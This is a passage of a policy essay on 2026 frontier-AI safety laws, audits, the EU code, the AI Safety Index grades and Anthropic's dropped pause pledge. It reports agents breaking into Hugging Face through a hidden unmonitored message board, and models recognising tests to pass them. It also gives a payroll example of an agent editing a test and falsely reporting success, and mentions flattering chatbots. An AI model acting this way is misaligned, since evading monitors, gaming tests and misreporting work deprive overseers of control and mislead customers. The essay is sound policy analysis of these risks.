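The reporting rules also have gaps. It is unclear whether the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 would count as a critical safety incident in any of the three states. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and the known costs of the break-in were far below $1 billion. The break-in could still count if a model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and thereby showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents' hidden message board might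 qualify, but OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the agents had merely used an unmonitored channel. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

Employees may be a better source of warnings. All three state laws are meant to expose problems, and those in California and Illinois also protect staff who report a serious danger or a violation. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents when they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR, so it might not protect a safety researcher in the position of Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI fired in a dispute over what he had told METR.

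### Following the framework, or having a good one

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any important departures from it and assess the company's internal controls. That assessment covers whether the senior people responsible for the framework have the power to carry it out. The auditor does not have to judge whether following the framework would prevent a catastrophe.

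This does not close the gap between means and ends that Bromley and Powell described. If a company promises to run a test for deception before each release, an auditor can confirm that staff ran it and that the model passed. The audit will find no problem even if the model recognised the test and changed its answers to pass. To judge whether the framework is adequate, an auditor would have to ask what sort of deceptive model the test could catch.

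Compliance audits are still useful because they make promises harder to ignore. If OpenAI had put its 2023 compute pledge in a framework covered by the Illinois law, an auditor would have had to ask how the company was counting the 20%, which Superalignment's own staff never found out.

Two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, proposed going further in a draft federal bill in June 2026. Government-licensed auditors would judge whether a company was doing enough about catastrophic risk and what it should do differently. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called this stronger than the Illinois audit. The draft did not force companies to act on the auditors' advice, but an aide to Trahan said the final bill would. In exchange, the bill would block state laws on AI development for three years. Transformer doubted that Congress would pass it.

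An audit of adequacy needs a standard for what is adequate, but no test shows when alignment is complete. Two competent auditors could therefore study the same model and disagree, and a company that disliked one opinion would look for another. In Illinois, developers will choose and pay their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. The law bars payments that depend on the audit's result and prohibits financial interests between developer and auditor, but an auditor who hopes to be rehired the next year still has a reason to be lenient.

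The EU code requires outside evaluators to test the models themselves, which gets closer to assessing adequacy. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. Few organisations can do this work, so the second exemption may apply often.

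### Does any law require alignment research?

None of the three state laws requires alignment research. A company with no alignment researchers could comply with all of them if it described its approach to the ten topics and followed that approach. It could address the risk that a model might get around oversight by listing the monitors it already had. If its framework promised research, the company would have to carry it out, which is a reason not to promise any.

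The EU's rules come closer because developers must reduce the risk of losing control, whatever their frameworks promise. If existing methods can't reduce that risk enough, a company has to find better ones or hold the model back. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also commits signers to giving the people who manage these risks appropriate staff, money and computing power. It sets no minimum share, but the AI Office can ask for the records, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could ask how much compute its Superalignment team was getting.

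The sponsors of the state laws do not seem to think their laws are enough. In September 2026, five legislators from California, New York and Illinois called on AI companies to agree immediately on a shared limit to the pace of development, one that third parties could verify. They wanted the limit to last until progress on alignment and safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They said they were appealing to the companies because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

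### Five companies' frameworks

The grades below come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against risks from advanced AI. Seven outside experts graded nine AI companies from A to F, using evidence available by June 3. "Existential safety" covers a company's strategy and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

| Company | Safety framework | Existential safety | Overall score (out of 4.3) |
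|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | D+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | D+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | 2.01 |
| Meta | C- | F | 1.32 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |

Leaders' concern about AI did not determine the quality of their companies' frameworks. Meta's framework got a better grade than xAI's, although Mark Zuckerberg of Meta dismissed talk of AI doomsday in 2017 as "pretty irresponsible". xAI's founder, Elon Musk, has warned about AI for more than a decade and signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. The panel credited Meta with strong analysis of possible threats. At xAI, the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure linking a dangerous test result to a decision about release.

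The chief executives of the other three companies have all called AI a possible threat to humanity, and those companies' frameworks scored higher than Meta's. This fits the view that a chief executive's concern leads to better frameworks, but five companies are too few to show it. Comparing xAI with Meta suggests that a worried founder achieves little without staff assigned to turn that worry into tests and rules.

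The grades also have limits. The panel marked mostly public documents and could not verify what companies said about themselves, so companies that describe their safety work well have an advantage over those that publish little about it. The reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Companies also get credit for endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence. The institute organised that statement, and the credit affects the overall score but not the framework grade.

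All five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover misalignment and the use of models inside the company, and Meta added provisions on loss of control. Anthropic's framework includes a commitment to third-party audits. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but a large developer in the state can no longer simply delete its framework. The other four companies in the index, Mistral and three Chinese firms, had published none.

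The institute found that, over roughly the same period, four of the five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Most frameworks also lacked numerical thresholds, and it was often unclear who could stop a release. OpenAI's leaders could overrule the company's internal safety advisers, although the board committee that Paul Christiano later joined has the final say on releases.

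The law may have contributed to these softer promises. SB 53 lets the state fine a company for breaking its own framework, but not for having a weak one. A company that writes "we will stop training if a model reaches this level" can break the law by continuing, while one that writes "we will consider stopping" can legally continue after considering it. No company has given this as its reason, and competition explains the change at least as well. Still, a legislator who wants firm promises should write some of them into the law, because companies that write their own will be tempted to make them easy to keep.

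### Anthropic's pause promise

Anthropic is the best test of whether believing in the danger is enough to make a developer keep its safety commitments. Its founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and its staff signed *Pacing the Frontier* at about three times OpenAI's rate. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally committed the company to pausing if its safety measures fell behind its models. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, and whether it would consider a pause now depends partly on what its competitors are doing.

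Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do research on the most advanced models, which could leave the world less safe. This is a serious argument, and people who think AI is very dangerous have particular reason to accept it, since they care most about who builds it first. Belief in the risk can strengthen a developer's safety promises, but it can also lead the developer to weaken them for this reason.

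Suppose three companies adopt this argument, and each writes in its framework that it will pause only if the other two do. Each then builds a model that alarms it, but none pauses because the others haven't. All three have followed their frameworks, and an Illinois auditor would have to report full compliance. One member of the Future of Life Institute's panel wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

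OpenAI has since shown that a company can pause alone for a short time without serious harm to its business. It paused some training for two weeks in August 2026 while its rivals carried on, and still released Astra in early September. A pause under Anthropic's old promise might have lasted much longer, because the company would have had to wait until its safeguards were ready. Anthropic could have dropped that open-ended commitment and kept one to short pauses.

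Anthropic's framework still contains commitments that expose the company to criticism. According to the Future of Life Institute, it provides for outside checks on whether Anthropic follows its own procedures and outside reviews of its risk reports. The reviewers of the risk reports can ask whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions, which an Illinois auditor does not have to do.

In the summer of 2026, however, the institute's reviewers noted that nobody had independently audited Anthropic's safety tests. One reviewer called the company's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate". Anthropic got the best grade of any company for its framework, but only a D+ for existential safety, the same as OpenAI. Its framework may be better partly because its staff believe in the danger. But its plan for controlling more capable models has not convinced outside experts,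 perhaps because nobody yet knows how to write one that would.

### What cheating rates measure

An outside group could also compare companies by giving their AI agents the same tasks and counting how often each agent cheated, instead of grading the companies' documents. If one agent cheated in 1% of runs and another in 50%, people could easily conclude that the first agent's company worked harder on alignment.

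That conclusion would not be justified, because two models from the same company could get very different rates even if both were developed under the same leaders and the same framework. Existing safety tests already show that a model can score well without serious preparation by its developer. The Chinese company Alibaba Cloud had published no safety framework and got an F for existential safety, but the Future of Life Institute's panel found that its models did better than expected on safety benchmarks.

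A cheating rate measures what a model did in particular situations. It can fall because researchers solved a general problem, because engineers trained the model on tasks that happened to resemble the test, or because the model learned to recognise tests. Work that takes years, such as finding out how to supervise a system more capable than its supervisors, might not change the rate at all. A company that spends heavily on alignment could therefore score worse than one that spends little.

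Such figures would still be useful to customers. A business choosing an agent to handle its accounts would want to know if one model cheated in half its runs and another in only 1%. If enough customers looked at the figures, developers would have a reason to improve them, whatever anyone thought about the risk of an AI takeover.

### What customers will pay for

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to repair its payroll software. The agent cannot find the fault, so it edits the test meant to reveal the fault and reports success. At the end of the month, the company pays 300 people the wrong amount. It complains to the agent's developer and may switch to another supplier. The developer sees this as a quality problem, so even a manager who thinks misalignment is science fiction will pay engineers to fix it.

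Commercial demand is the most dependable source of money for some alignment work. It doesn't rely on a sympathetic executive, and it grows as customers give agents more responsibility. The resulting methods for catching an agent that fakes its results could also help catch one with worse intentions.

However, customers can only punish developers for failures they notice. A model trained not to cheat may cheat less, or it may cheat just as often and hide it better. Complaints fall either way, so the manager has little reason to pay for research that would distinguish the two. Similarly, if an agent does something disastrous once in ten million tasks, most customers will never see it, so a developer that spends heavily to prevent it will have no visible improvement to show them.

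Some harm also falls on people who are not customers. OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had not deployed them. A customer might even be pleased with an agent that got results this way, at least until the break-in was discovered. In other cases, customers like the harmful behaviour. One reviewer on the Future of Life Institute's panel described chatbots that flatter users in distress as alignment arguably "working 'too well'". A company that measures satisfaction may be slow to correct a model that tells people what they want to hear.

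An AI system that helps to build its own successor would first be used inside the company, where a fault could spread before anyone could buy the product. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers had finished their work only "after some period of broad internal use". The state laws require developers to assess the risks of internal use and send summaries to officials. Those officials must keep the summaries confidential, so outside researchers cannot check the quality of the assessments.

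Research on supervising AI that is more capable than people has the weakest support. Customers are not asking for it, because they cannot yet buy such systems and would struggle to judge whether the research had worked. State law does not require it. At most companies, it still depends on managers choosing to give it compute they could use for the next product.
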